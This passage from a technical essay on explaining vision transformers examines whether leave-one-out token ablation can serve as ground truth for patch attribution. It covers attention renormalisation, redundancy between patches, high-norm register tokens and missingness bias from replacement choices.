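where aⱼ is the attention weight of patch j and the weights sum to one. To keep it simple, let vⱼ be a single number, the evidence for the class in patch j, and let the class token pay no attention to itself. If a researcher drops patch i from the sequence, the softmax spreads the missing weight over the rest by dividing every remaining weight by 1 − aᵢ. The new average is

F without i = (F − aᵢvᵢ) / (1 − aᵢ)

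and subtracting it from F gives the leave-one-out score:

LOOᵢ = aᵢ(vᵢ − F) / (1 − aᵢ)

*Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) derives the same expression in an appendix, as a step towards a formula for Shapley values. Because of the bracketed term, the score depends on how far the patch's evidence lies above or below the average, not on how much evidence the patch has.

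Suppose four patches receive equal attention and have values 4, 4, 4 and 0, so the output F is their average, 3. Dropping one of the 4s lowers the average to 8/3, for a score of 0.33. Dropping the patch with value 0 raises it to 4, for a score of −1. The patch with no evidence therefore has the largest score in absolute terms. If all four values are 4, the output rises to 4, but every score is 0. With equal attention, the scores always add up to zero.

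The same pattern holds for any number of patches. Suppose a fraction p of the patches have the value c and the rest have the value zero, again with equal attention. The scores of the patches with evidence are proportional to c(1 − p), and those of the empty patches to −cp. The object's patches therefore have the larger scores in magnitude when the object fills less than half the image, and the empty background patches do when it fills more than half.

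Shapley values reduce this effect but don't eliminate it. If the output with no patches is 0, the Shapley values are about 1.36 for each patch with value 4 and −1.08 for the empty patch, which add up to 3.

Gradients don't help much either. Leemann and colleagues give each token a presence weight that varies from 1 to 0. The derivative of F with respect to that weight, at full presence, is aᵢ(vᵢ − F), which is the leave-one-out score without its denominator. In the four-patch example, the derivatives are 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and −0.75, so the empty patch still has the largest score in absolute value. With attention spread evenly over 196 patches, the two measures differ by about half a percent. They differ substantially only when one token holds most of the attention. At aᵢ = 0.9, the leave-one-out score is ten times the derivative.

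The result does change if the researcher keeps the token and its attention weight but sets its value to zero. The scores are then aᵢvᵢ, or 1, 1, 1 and 0. CP-LRP divides a readout in the same way, because it treats the attention weights as constants and passes relevance back only through the values. You et al. found that this made CP-LRP agree with leave-one-out better than AttnLRP did in BERT. They suspect the cause is AttnLRP's softmax rule, which uses a linear approximation that may miss the effect of removing a whole token. However, they measured agreement by correlation, which ignores constant shifts. In the four-patch example, the scores 1, 1, 1, 0 correlate perfectly with 0.33, 0.33, 0.33, −1, even though the empty patch scores 0 in the first set and −1 in the second.

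A real vision transformer adds the attention output from many heads to the class token's vector, passes the sum through a feed-forward network, and repeats this over twelve layers. From the second layer on, removing one patch also changes the values of the others, so a trained model is unlikely to produce these exact numbers. The derivation shows that removing a token also changes the attention weight of every other token, and that this alone is enough to make the score differ from the patch's own evidence.

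### The proof that attention is not additive

An additive model gives each token a weight, which may depend on its position, and outputs the sum of the weights plus a constant. Leemann and colleagues prove that no single-layer transformer can match such a model on all sequences up to a given length, unless the output is constant or depends only on the first token.

The proof needs only sequences that repeat one token, such as "perfect", "perfect perfect" and so on.

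1. All tokens in the sequence are identical, so they have the same query, key and value vectors.
2. With k copies, the softmax gives each a weight of 1/k.
3. The attention output is k times (1/k) · v, which is v for every k.
4. The rest of the network therefore receives the same input however long the sequence is, and it produces the same output.
5. An additive model has to change its output when another copy arrives, provided the token's weight at that position isn't zero, so the two can't be the same function.

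Adding heads doesn't change this, because no head's output depends on the length. Adding layers doesn't change it either, because every token leaves the first layer with the same vector, so the same is true of the second. In the deletion formula, every value equals the average, so every leave-one-out score is zero.

To test whether trained models behave this way, Leemann and colleagues generated texts from ten words with fixed weights between −1.5 and 1.5, so that the correct log-odds were exactly additive. Plain fully connected networks learned the rule reasonably well, but BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2, three transformers for text, gave almost the same output however often the word "perfect" appeared. Shapley values computed on BERT and GPT-2 overestimated the word's true weight of 1.5 for short sequences and underestimated it for long ones, as one would expect if the method divides a nearly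 constant output among more and more copies.

Leemann and colleagues conclude that a single score per token can't describe a transformer, and they propose two. Their model, SLALOM, gives each token a value v, which is what the output would be if the token stood alone, and an importance s, which determines how much weight the token gets in company:

F = Σ αᵢ v(tᵢ), with αᵢ = exp(s(tᵢ)) / Σ exp(s(tⱼ))

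In a film review, "the" had a positive value but very low importance, so other words easily outweighed it. Both scores come from running the model on altered inputs. In principle, the values can be computed from single-token inputs and the importances from two-token inputs. This is numerically unstable, so Leemann and colleagues fit the scores to many samples instead.

Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten random tokens from a text and predicted the change in output. The version of SLALOM fitted to such removals had up to 70% less squared error than the next-best method. On a benchmark that uses only the ranking of tokens, it did about as well as sampled Shapley values. SLALOM's second number for each token evidently matters more for predicting the size of an effect than for ordering the tokens. Leemann and colleagues compared their predictions with the measured effect of removing tokens.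 They accept ablation outputs as facts about the model and dispute only that one number per token can summarise them.

SLALOM can't represent AND, where the output depends on two tokens appearing together. If each token alone produces an output of 0, both values are 0, and so is any weighted average of them. SLALOM therefore captures the redundancy that averaging creates, but not cases where both tokens are needed. Leemann and colleagues say that it doesn't cover the effects of whole phrases.

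This work concerns text, and some of the proof's assumptions don't hold for image patches. Position vectors make two identical patches of sky different tokens. The same problem arises with text, but Leemann and colleagues argue that position vectors would let a network count tokens only in theory, because the feed-forward layers would have to undo the softmax for an enormous number of possible sequences. Their experiments used models that kept position vectors. A separate class token also weakens the exact argument. It receives some of the attention, and its share shrinks as copies of a patch token are added, so the number of copies affects the output.

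The most important detail of the proof is that it compares sequences of different lengths, while a standard vision transformer processes 196 patches for every image. With a fixed number of patches and equal, constant attention, the average is the sum of the values divided by that number, which is an additive function that the theorem does not rule out. The theorem becomes relevant when someone shortens the sequence, as Solha Kang and colleagues do in their ablations, because dropping tokens turns even an additive average into a function with interactions. Replacing a patch's content keeps the length fixed and avoids this particular problem, but it requires a replacement value.

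### How far off single scores can be

*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) examines the more general question of how well any set of single-feature scores can predict the effects of removing groups of features. For every possible group, it compares the actual drop when the group is removed with the sum of the group's scores, then adds up the errors.

The simplest case in You et al. is the product of d features that are all 1. Removing any one or more of them lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the scores in every group would have to sum to exactly 1. This is impossible even with two features, because each score and their sum would all have to be 1. You et al. derive a lower bound on the total error and compute it for up to 20 features. Based on a fitted curve, they conjecture that the bound grows exponentially.

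The fitted total error grows exponentially, by a factor of about 1.94 with each added feature, but the number of possible groups doubles, so the average error per group slowly shrinks. At 20 features, the curve gives a total error of about 185,000 across about a million groups, or roughly 0.18 per group.

That figure is for the best possible scores, and leave-one-out does much worse. It gives every feature a score of 1. A typical group contains ten features, so leave-one-out predicts a drop of 10 where the real drop is 1, and its average error is about 9, or nine times the entire output. Shapley values of 1/20 have an average error of about 0.5. No list of single scores can be right about a product, but leave-one-out is a bad choice for predicting joint removals because other scores give much smaller errors.

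Insertion tests give a very different result for the same function. When features are added to an empty input, a product stays at zero until the last feature is added, so scores of zero for every feature correctly predict the output for every group except the complete one. You et al. needed a slightly more complex function, the sum of two overlapping products, to show that insertion error also grows, though much more slowly than deletion error.

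You and colleagues also prove that if a function is a sum of k products, scores for at most k suitable groups of features predict every insertion and deletion without error. When removal means setting a feature to zero, these scores are the non-zero terms m(T) of the subset expansion. But someone has to find the groups, since a trained vision transformer doesn't come with a list of them. You and colleagues blame the failure of single scores on correlated features, which may be misleading because, as Butler and colleagues stress, an interaction comes from how the model combines its inputs and can exist whether or not they are correlated in the data.

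### Overdetermination

The OR problem is an example of what philosophers call **overdetermination**. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) retells the standard example, in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, the rocks arrive together, and the bottle breaks. It would have broken even if one of them hadn't thrown. If a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, then neither rock caused the bottle to break. David Lewis, who based his theory of causation on this kind of dependence, held that it is sufficient for causation but not necessary. A leave-one-out score of zero therefore doesn't prove that a patch played no part in the model's output.

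Mueller describes how two neurons could both push a third towards its maximum. Either one alone takes it nearly all the way, so removing one has little effect. He distinguishes this from preemption, in which one cause is active and keeps a backup inactive. Language models contain attention heads that take over when researchers ablate the heads that normally do a task. Mueller writes that single ablations would find the active cause and miss the backup, which seems right only if the backup is weaker. If the backup is a perfect substitute, removing the active cause changes nothing, so ablation misses both.

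Mueller argues that missing a few causes can matter even when there are many candidates, because the omissions may not be random. Models may store some kinds of features more redundantly than others. In images, large objects are a likely example, because they cover many patches that show much the same thing, whereas a watermark may cover only one. Leave-one-out could then score every patch of the object near zero and the watermark higher, even if erasing the whole object would ruin the prediction and erasing the watermark would barely affect it.

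This error could affect the outside-to-inside ratios of Solha Kang and colleagues. It may partly explain why their noise test, which disturbed the whole object at once, often disagreed with the ratios. That is a guess, and differences between noise and removal could explain the disagreement just as well.

In July 2024, Mueller knew of no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He thought that several causes of one effect would often add up, in which case ablating them one at a time finds them all. Researchers have since measured how strongly image patches interact.

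Mueller recommends intervening in both directions, adding a component where it is absent as well as removing it where it is present. The table of small functions partly supports this. Removing one token changes the output of AND but not OR, while inserting one does the reverse, so using both interventions detects the tokens' contribution in either case. But when the output needs any two of three tokens, removing one from the full set or inserting one into an empty set changes nothing. Only interventions on pairs reveal that the tokens matter, so Mueller also recommends searching over sets of components.

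### The reply from marginal effects

A defender of ablation can accept all these examples and still hold that leave-one-out is correct, because it measures a token's **marginal effect**, the change in output when only that token is removed. That effect is zero for each of the two goldfish. The empty patch in the attention example lowers the average because it takes a quarter of the attention and adds nothing, so a score of −1 correctly describes what would happen without it. Mueller takes much the same position, since he considers removal tests sufficient for studying neural networks as long as people interpret them correctly.

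This reply seems sound, but it limits how the score can be used. If the score is a marginal effect, it is not a share of the output, and the sum of several patches' scores has no clear meaning. Even the practical question that made ablation attractive often involves several patches. To find out what the classifier would predict without a watermark that covers six patches, one has to remove all six in one run, because the sum of six leave-one-out scores can be too high or too low by any amount.

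A marginal effect also can't show that an attribution method is wrong if the method is meant to measure something else. In the photograph with two goldfish, integrated gradients or Shapley values might give each fish half the credit. Leave-one-out gives each fish a score of zero, so by that standard the map is wrong about both. But removing both fish would lower the output from 1 to 0. Adding the map's scores correctly predicts that drop, while adding the leave-one-out scores predicts no drop.

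The best defence of ablation as ground truth is probably to use the whole function f(S), the outputs for every possible set of tokens, as the reference. Leave-one-out, Shapley values and the terms m(T) can all be derived from f(S), but computing it would take 2¹⁹⁶ forward passes, which is infeasible. Leave-one-out also becomes just one of several ways to summarise the ablation results, and the results give no reason to prefer it.

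## How strongly image patches interact in trained vision transformers

No one can run a vision transformer on all 2¹⁹⁶ subsets of its patch tokens, so researchers have run trained models on large samples of them. Redundancy seems to be the most common interaction in these samples, which means that leave-one-out scores tend to be too small. The experiments also showed that some patch tokens hold information about the whole image, which the algebra doesn't predict. This is a problem because removing one of these tokens inside the network takes away much more than the content of its own patch.

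### Classification with most of the image missing

*Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021) measured how accurately models classified the 50,000 ImageNet validation images when some of the patches in each image were blacked out. With half of the patches blacked out at random, DeiT-S, a vision transformer with 22 million parameters, classified 70% of the images correctly. ResNet50, a convolutional network of about the same size, reached 0.1%, the accuracy expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. The larger DeiT-B still reached 37% with 90% of the patches blacked out, leaving only about 20 of 196 visible. The transformers also did better than ResNet50 when Naseer and colleagues used the attention of a DINO model to locate the object and the background, and blacked out mainly one or the other.

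The class token changed fairly little too. In DeiT-B, the correlation between its final values on the occluded and full images was 0.90 with a quarter of the patches missing, 0.77 with half missing and 0.56 with three quarters missing. For ResNet50's features, the correlation was only 0.32 with a quarter missing. Naseer and colleagues also found that the transformer's later layers concentrate their attention on the patches that remain visible.

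*Intriguing Properties of Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) repeats the test and again finds vision transformers more robust than ResNet50. It also finds that models that answer questions about images are fairly robust. These models mostly use a vision transformer to process the images.

More recent work removes even more tokens. LLaVA-1.5-7B, one of these question-answering models, normally receives 576 visual tokens per image. *DCP-Prune* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cut this to 16 and kept 92.1% of the model's average performance on five benchmarks, compared with between 81.8% and 89.4% for five earlier methods. The 92.1% figure overstates how dispensable the other 560 tokens are, because the method copies some of their content into similar, nearby tokens before discarding them. It scores each token partly by the effect of ablating it and partly by how much it differs from the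 other tokens, since methods that select by importance alone tend to keep near-duplicates.

If a model can lose 98 random patches and usually still give the right answer, losing one random patch will seldom change the answer. This robustness doesn't prove that the patches interact, because an additive model with its evidence spread evenly over the image would lose half of its score for the correct class when those 98 patches were removed, and that class could easily remain in first place. Accuracy is also a coarse measure, because confidence can fall from 0.9 to 0.4 without changing the predicted class. Detecting an interaction requires measuring the same patch's effect with different sets of other patches present.

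### Several groups of patches that each suffice

Jiang, Khorram and Li, in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (2024), looked for the smallest parts of an image that a model needs. They divided each image into a 7 × 7 grid, so each square covers four patch tokens of a standard vision transformer. They showed the model a few squares and blurred the rest. A **minimal sufficient set** is a group of squares that gives at least 90% of the model's confidence on the full image, while no smaller group inside it does. There are too many groups to try them all, so they used beam search, keeping only the five most promising combinations at each step.

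Next, they took each minimal sufficient set and deleted squares from it one at a time, following each branch until the confidence fell below half of its full-image value. They counted the subsets that stayed above several thresholds. These are the averages per image over the first 5,000 ImageNet validation images:

| Model | Sufficient sets | Squares per set | Subsets keeping 80% | Subsets keeping 50% |
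|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 8.95 | 7.72 | 72 | 2,408 |
| Swin-T | 8.90 | 8.01 | 222 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | 10.22 | 5.77 | 58 | 468 |
| ResNet50 | 6.76 | 7.28 | 54 | 297 |

Swin-T is a transformer that computes attention within small windows of the image. The distilled DeiT-S has nearly the same design as DeiT-S, but it was trained partly to imitate a convolutional network.

The second column explains why single-patch scores can be so small. Suppose that showing the model more of the image never lowers its confidence. If a square lies outside at least one sufficient set, removing it from the full image leaves that set complete, so the model keeps at least 90% of its original confidence. The square's leave-one-out score is therefore at most a tenth of that confidence, however heavily the model relies on the square in other sets. Only a square that belongs to every sufficient set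 can score higher. The assumption doesn't always hold. In one photograph of a harvester, a few squares on their own gave some models 116% to 135% of their full-image confidence, so the rest of the image must have lowered it.

The sets can also overlap. On average, DeiT-S has nine sets of about eight squares, which would take up roughly 69 squares if none were shared. The grid has only 49, so in a typical image some squares must belong to more than one set. If a square showing a bird's head belonged to all nine, removing it would break every set the search found, and its leave-one-out score could be large. We therefore can't infer from the number of sets how many squares have misleadingly low scores.

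### A sum or an OR

Mingqi Jiang and colleagues distinguish two ways models cope with missing patches. A *disjunctive* model needs nearly all the patches in any one of several small combinations, like an OR of several ANDs. They put ResNet50 and the distilled transformers in this group. In a *compositional* model, confidence builds up over many patches and falls gradually as patches are removed, which they compare to a "linear or sublinear sum". They classify DeiT-S and Swin-T as compositional.

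This description partly supports ablation. If the output is a linear sum, leave-one-out scores are exactly right. If it is sublinear, so that each added patch contributes less than the one before, the scores are too small but may still rank the patches sensibly. But the gradual decline occurs within a set of about eight squares, with the other 41 already blurred, whereas leave-one-out starts from the complete image, where the other sufficient sets are intact. The finding therefore supports ablation scores from heavily masked images, such as the random ablations behind AT2, more than scores from removing one patch from a full image.

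The counts in the last column of the table also depend on the size of the sets, because the number of possible subsets doubles with every extra square. The sets for DeiT-S have about two more squares than those for its distilled version, which by itself would give about four times as many subsets. The actual ratio is about five, so much of the difference may come from set size and not from a more gradual decline in confidence. ResNet50 is a better comparison because its sets are nearly as large as those of DeiT-S. Only an eighth as many of its subsets keep half the confidence.

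The difference appears to come from normalisation, the rescaling of a network's internal values after many of its steps, rather than from attention. Transformers usually use layer normalisation, which rescales the channels of a token together, while older convolutional networks use batch normalisation, which treats each channel separately. When Mingqi Jiang and colleagues retrained a variant of Swin-T with batch normalisation, the number of subsets that kept half the confidence fell from 4,276 to 943, although the subsets were almost the same size (7.46 and 7.18 squares). The same change in ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, reduced the number from 3,090 to 673. Neither change reduced accuracy. Jiang and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation lets a few large activations dominate the prediction, so losing one of them greatly weakens it.

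Two transformers with the same attention and similar accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how their patches combine. Checking that ablation scores add up in one model doesn't show that they add up in another.

### Redundancy that comes from the probability scale

All of these counts use the class probability, which can't exceed 1. This limit can produce many sufficient sets even in a model that only sums the evidence from each patch.

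In a hypothetical model with ten squares, each visible square adds 1 to the log-odds of the class, ln(p/(1 − p)), which are −4 when no square is visible. With all ten visible, the log-odds are 6 and the probability is 0.998. Removing one square lowers the probability to 0.993, so each leave-one-out score is about 0.004. The ten scores add up to about 0.04, although removing all ten squares lowers the probability by 0.98.

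In this model, any seven squares form a minimal sufficient set, because seven give a probability of 0.953 and six give only 0.881. There are 120 such sets, and removing up to three squares from any of them still leaves half the original confidence. The squares don't interact on the log-odds scale, and leave-one-out gives each one its correct score of 1, but a search for sufficient sets would still find a great deal of redundancy and a gradual decline in confidence.

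The counts from DeiT-S and Swin-T therefore can't show how much of their redundancy arises inside the network and how much in the final conversion to probabilities. If the question is about the probability, the redundancy is real either way. Solha Kang and colleagues measured drops in probability in their study of spurious correlations, so confidently classified images would have given them small scores for this reason alone. Measuring the logit instead would avoid at least this part of the problem.

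### The same patch in different company

Monte Carlo Token Pruning (Wyatt, Willoughby and colleagues, 2026, *Token Pruning Needs a Protected Sink Token*) comes closer to measuring interactions directly. It runs a vision transformer normally up to a chosen layer, keeps a random 10% or so of the patch tokens (typically about 40 of 441), and runs the remaining layers on those alone. It does this 1,000 times for each image. A token's impact is the average probability of the predicted class in the runs that kept the token, minus the average in the runs that removed it.

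Choosing the tokens uniformly at random didn't work well. In DINOv3, a recent model trained without labels, the average size of an impact was only 0.02. Forty-four tokens scattered over a photograph of a dog will usually include some of the head, body and background. The model can make much the same prediction from any such sample, so any one token hardly matters. Wyatt and colleagues therefore keep square blocks of 3 × 3 or 7 × 7 tokens, which leave out whole regions of the image. With blocks, the average impact was between 0.07 and 0.21, depending on block size.

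This is good evidence that neighbouring patches can substitute for one another. Block sampling keeps or removes a token together with its neighbours, so the token's score includes part of theirs. The larger numbers are therefore closer to the relevance of a region than to that of one patch, and they don't mean that block sampling measures single tokens more accurately.

They then varied how many tokens each run kept. If the patches didn't interact, a token's impact would be the same whether the model saw a tenth of the image or three quarters of it. In DINOv3, the average impact fell tenfold as the intended share of kept tokens rose from 10% to 75%. In the earlier expansion, this means the negative interaction terms outweigh the positive ones, so the patches are redundant on balance. Leave-one-out is above this range, since it keeps every token but one.

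The maps also became less focused on the object. Wyatt and colleagues measure the share of positive impact that falls outside a hand-drawn box around the object, corrected for the size of the box, so that 1 means the impact is spread evenly over the image. For DINOv3, this rose from 0.31 to 0.64 as the model kept more tokens. A leave-one-out map might be even less focused, but this extrapolation is uncertain, because in the ImageNet study by Solha Kang and colleagues the average leave-one-out score was still clearly higher inside the box than outside it. The probability ceiling probably contributes here too, because Wyatt and colleagues attribute the drop in impact to more predictions surviving when more tokens remain.

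Redundancy depends on what the image shows. The evidence for a jigsaw puzzle is spread over many patches, and the prediction often survives when most of them are removed, while the evidence for a screwdriver is concentrated in a few patches. Across ImageNet classes in DINOv3, how widely the impact of removing patches was spread correlated at 0.86 with how often the prediction survived. The ranking of classes by how often the prediction survived was also similar across seven of the eight models tested, with correlations between 0.70 and 0.96, so a good deal of the redundancy must come from the images themselves.

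Wyatt and colleagues removed tokens at four depths, from before the first layer to three quarters of the way through the network, and compared how the resulting maps ranked the tokens. For the same seven models, the average rank correlation between depths was between 0.75 and 0.91. These are best-case figures, because the researchers used the same random selections at every depth. Even so, the choice of depth seems to matter much less than one might have feared. For the eighth model, SigLIP 2, the correlation was only 0.28.

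### Patch tokens that hold information about the whole image

SigLIP 2 fails because of an unusual way that many vision transformers use their background patches. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) compared the norms (vector lengths) of patch tokens at the output of the largest DINOv2 model. Most were below 100, but 2.37% were above 150, roughly ten times the norm of ordinary tokens. These high-norm tokens were mostly on plain background patches that looked very similar to their neighbours, and they started to stand out around layer 15 of 40.

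To find out what these tokens contain, Darcet and colleagues trained linear models on one token at a time. The models recovered the position of an ordinary token in 41.7% of cases and that of a high-norm token in 22.8%. They also reconstructed a patch's pixels less accurately from high-norm tokens. But high-norm tokens were better for identifying what the whole image showed. On a set of aircraft photographs, a model given one high-norm token was 79.1% accurate, compared with 17.1% for one ordinary token. On ImageNet the gap was much smaller, 69.0% against 65.8%.

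They concluded that the model learns to recognise patches that add little information and reuses their tokens to store and process information about the whole image. To test this, they trained models with a few extra tokens, called **registers**, that don't correspond to any part of the image. The high-norm patch tokens disappeared, presumably because the model no longer needed them. Other researchers call high-norm tokens *sink tokens* because other tokens attend to them so strongly.

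Not every vision transformer has high-norm patches. Darcet and colleagues found none in DINO, and in DINOv2 they found them only in the three largest of six sizes. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) also found them in small models, including DeiT3-S and OpenCLIP-B, but not in DINO or DINOv2-B. Attention maps aren't a reliable way to find these patches. Baxevanakis and colleagues show that some patches in DINOv2-L receive very high attention from the class token without having a high norm.

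The stored information has little to do with the patch it sits on, which is the important point for ablation. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) traced the high norms in an OpenCLIP model to fewer than ten neurons in the sixth layer. By changing where these neurons were active, they could move the high norm to any patch, or to an extra blank token outside the image. With the high norm moved to the blank token, the model classified ImageNet images as well as before. When they switched the neurons off without moving the high norm elsewhere, performance fell by about 20%.

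Suppose the storage token is on a patch of sky. Removing it halfway through the network may sharply lower the output, in which case the heat map will mark that patch as highly relevant. If the storage token had been on a patch of grass, the grass would have received the high score. The score is correct for the token but misleading about the sky, because the token may by then contain little information about the sky itself.

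Wyatt and colleagues tested how much this matters. Most vision transformers have a class token, registers or both, and pruning methods always keep these. SigLIP 2 has neither, so its high-norm tokens can only form on patches, where random pruning usually removes them. The table gives their results for removing about 90% of the patch tokens before the seventh layer:

| Model and change | Predictions that survive | Impact outside the object (1 = evenly spread) |
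|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 | 8.7% | 0.95 |
| SigLIP 2, always keeping the five highest-norm tokens | 36.6% | 0.36 |
| SigLIP 2, always keeping five random tokens | 11.7% | 1.02 |
| DINOv3 | 49.4% | 0.30 |
| DINOv3 without its class token and registers | 3.9% | 0.41 |

The SigLIP 2 map highlights the object only when five high-norm tokens out of 441 are protected from ablation. Without this protection, the patches with the highest average impact were along the edges and in the corners of the image, where the high-norm tokens also tended to form. The control with five random tokens shows that the improvement doesn't come simply from keeping more of the image. SigLIP 2 is only one model, but encoders of its family are common in vision-language systems.

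The effect of removing a token depends greatly on the stage at which it is removed. Solha Kang and colleagues drop tokens before the first layer, when no patch token has received any information from the others. Removing a piece of sky at that stage removes only the sky, and the model can still build its storage on another patch. As expected, protecting the five highest-norm tokens before the first layer hardly helped SigLIP 2. Its map was poor even for removal at the input, with 0.94 of the impact measure outside the object, possibly because the model rarely builds any storage when 90% of its tokens are missing. By the sixth layer, it had a high-norm token in only 7% of such runs. Dropping one token out of 441 is a much milder change, so this doesn't show that ordinary leave-one-out at the input has the same problem.

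### Redundant registers and a possible counterexample

Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, report a result that seems to contradict all this. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that split a token's vector into many features, with only a few active at once. Removing the five most active features from high-norm patch tokens in DINOv2-small changed the model's later representations by 0.31%, less than the 0.65% for a control. If these tokens stored essential information, the change should have been larger.

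However, this is weak evidence because Varma and colleagues used DINOv2-small, one of the sizes in which Darcet and colleagues saw no high-norm tokens. They selected the top 2.37% of tokens by norm at layer 8, which yields a group of that size whether or not any tokens stand out. Varma and colleagues may therefore have studied ordinary tokens with slightly longer vectors.

Their experiment with registers is more useful because it measures the effect of removing tokens both singly and together. The model had four registers. When they replaced one with its average value, the similarity between the new and original representations fell by only about 0.01. When they replaced a second one as well, it fell by about 0.50. If each of the two scores about 0.01 by itself, the scores add up to 0.02, a twenty-fifth of the joint effect, so single removals alone would suggest that the registers do almost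 nothing.

This result, from a trained vision transformer, is nearly the OR function in the table of small examples. Registers aren't image patches, and patches may be much less redundant. But the result shows that an error this large can occur in practice, and that testing a pair is enough to find it.

### Which way the scores are wrong

Redundancy makes scores too low, and the experiments with DINOv3 suggest that it lowers some scores more than others, so the heat map may also rank patches incorrectly. When more tokens were present, a larger share of the impact fell outside the object. This gives some support to the earlier worry that a leave-one-out map may score a watermark above every patch of a large object.

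Joint need, where a model needs several patches together, makes scores too high. It certainly exists within the minimal sufficient sets, where removing any one square lowers confidence below the 90% threshold, and often far below it in ResNet50. On a complete image, the other sets usually hide this effect, so it should appear mainly when the same patches belong to every set, as the handle and tip of a screwdriver might. This seems more likely for small objects than for large ones, and more likely in models with batch normalisation than in standard vision transformers. There is much less evidence on how often joint need occurs than there is for redundancy.

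An ablation may measure the total effect of removing a token accurately, but if the token stores global information, the map wrongly assigns that effect to the background patch where the token sits. This is mainly a risk when ablating tokens inside the network. It is fairly easy to check for by looking at the token norms in that layer, or by repeating the ablation at the input and seeing whether the high score remains.

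When tokens are removed from a standard vision transformer at the input, leave-one-out is therefore most likely to err by underestimating a patch's relevance. A high score is fairly good evidence that the output depends on the patch, because the model couldn't compensate using the remaining patches, unless the removal itself disturbed the model. A score near zero is much weaker evidence that the patch is irrelevant. If a gradient map highlights a patch that leave-one-out scores near zero, it would be premature to call the map wrong before also removing the surrounding region.

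## Whether a token can be removed without changing anything else

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a 0.90 probability of showing a goldfish, and painting one patch black lowers the probability to 0.80. The patch's leave-one-out score is 0.10. Now suppose that replacing the patch with other plausible content would give an average probability of 0.88. Then losing the patch's original content accounts for only 0.02 of the score, and the black square accounts for the other 0.08.

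Any ablation score splits in this way. Let f(N) be the output on the full image, f\*(S) the average output over all images that match the visible patches S, and fᵣ(S) the output the model actually gives when a researcher removes the other patches by method r. Then

LOOᵢ = [f(N) − f\*(N without i)] + [f\*(N without i) − fᵣ(N without i)]

The first bracket is the effect of losing the patch's information, and the second is the effect of the removal itself. The experiment measures only their sum. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman et al., 2022) introduced the term missingness bias for the second effect. If this bias were equal for every patch, it would shift the whole map by a constant and leave the ranking unchanged. But it probably varies, since a black square changes a patch of snow far more than a patch of night sky.

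### What each replacement leaves behind and what it adds

A patch painted black still becomes a token with a query, a key and a value, because a vision transformer adds a position vector to every patch, and usually a bias too. The other tokens still attend to it, and it supplies whatever the model has learned to associate with a black square. Black is nevertheless the most popular choice, on the loose idea that inputs near zero are neutral. Painting an already dark patch black removes very little. Many pipelines also subtract the average colour before the image reaches the model, so setting the inputs to zero after that step produces a grey patch instead of a black one.

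Blurring a patch avoids the hard edges but keeps the colours and coarse shapes. When Jain and colleagues blurred entire ImageNet photographs with a standard deviation of 10 pixels, they could still roughly tell by eye what many of the images showed. A score from blurring therefore measures only the effect of losing detail, and probably understates the patch's contribution.

A researcher can also set a token's vector to zero after the model has turned the patch into a token. This keeps the position information unless the model has already added the position vector. Either way, the token stays in the sequence. Even a token whose key is zero gets a raw attention score of 0, which the softmax turns into a weight proportional to e⁰ = 1, more than a token with a negative score would get. Each layer also adds its output to the token's vector, so the vector starts to gain content after the first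 layer, and the model can use it to store information.

A patch filled with the mean colour, like a black one, is a flat square of a kind that real photographs seldom contain. Jain and colleagues tested the dataset's mean colour and random colours on a convolutional network, and the resulting bias closely resembled the bias from black. An average of many token vectors has a similar weakness, because it may not resemble any real token. Using a real patch from another photograph solves that problem but adds evidence about whatever that photograph showed.

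A mask token is a learned vector that indicates hidden input. BERT learned one while being trained to predict hidden words. For a model trained without a mask token, the vector is an arbitrary input. Even in a model trained with one, the mask token still occupies a place in the sequence, carries position information and receives a share of the attention.

Dropping the token removes all of these without replacing them. It is the cleanest of the six options, but it still affects the remaining tokens.

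### The attention that a missing token leaves behind

As the deletion formula showed, the remaining tokens take over a dropped token's attention. The same reasoning extends to replacements. Let F₋ᵢ be the output of one attention head with patch i dropped. If a replacement receives attention b and carries the value r, the output is

F with the replacement = F₋ᵢ + b(r − F₋ᵢ)

Dropping is the case b = 0. In the earlier example, four patches with the values 4, 4, 4 and 0 received equal attention, and the output was their average, 3. The scores depend on what happens to the ablated patch:

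| The ablated patch is | Score of a patch with value 4 | Score of the patch with value 0 |
|---|---|---|
| dropped | 0.33 | −1 |
| replaced by a patch with value 0 | 1 | 0 |
| replaced by an average patch (value 3) | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| replaced by a patch that counts against the class (value −2) | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The ranking stays the same in this small example, but the empty patch can look harmful, irrelevant or helpful. A neutral replacement, meaning one with the value 0, would recover each patch's own evidence here, but dropping the token doesn't. Nobody knows in advance which replacement is neutral in a trained network, or whether the same one would work for every class.

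Renormalisation has a larger effect when the removed token had more attention. If attention is spread evenly over 196 patches and a class token, removing one patch raises every other weight by about 0.5%, and removing half the patches roughly doubles the remaining weights. If a single removed token had 30% of the attention, the other weights rise by 43%.

*Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (Covert, Kim and Lee, 2022) describes a way to get the effect of dropping tokens without shortening the sequence. In every layer, the method sets the raw attention scores of the removed tokens to minus infinity before the softmax. Those tokens then get zero weight, and the weights of the remaining tokens sum to one. When the prediction comes from the class token, the result is the same as for the shorter sequence. A model that averages all its tokens at the end must also leave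 the masked ones out of that average.

One could instead set the token's weights to zero after the softmax. The remaining weights then keep their old values, but they no longer sum to one, and the head's output shrinks. Removing a term from a weighted average therefore changes either the other weights or their total.

### Why the other tokens keep their positions

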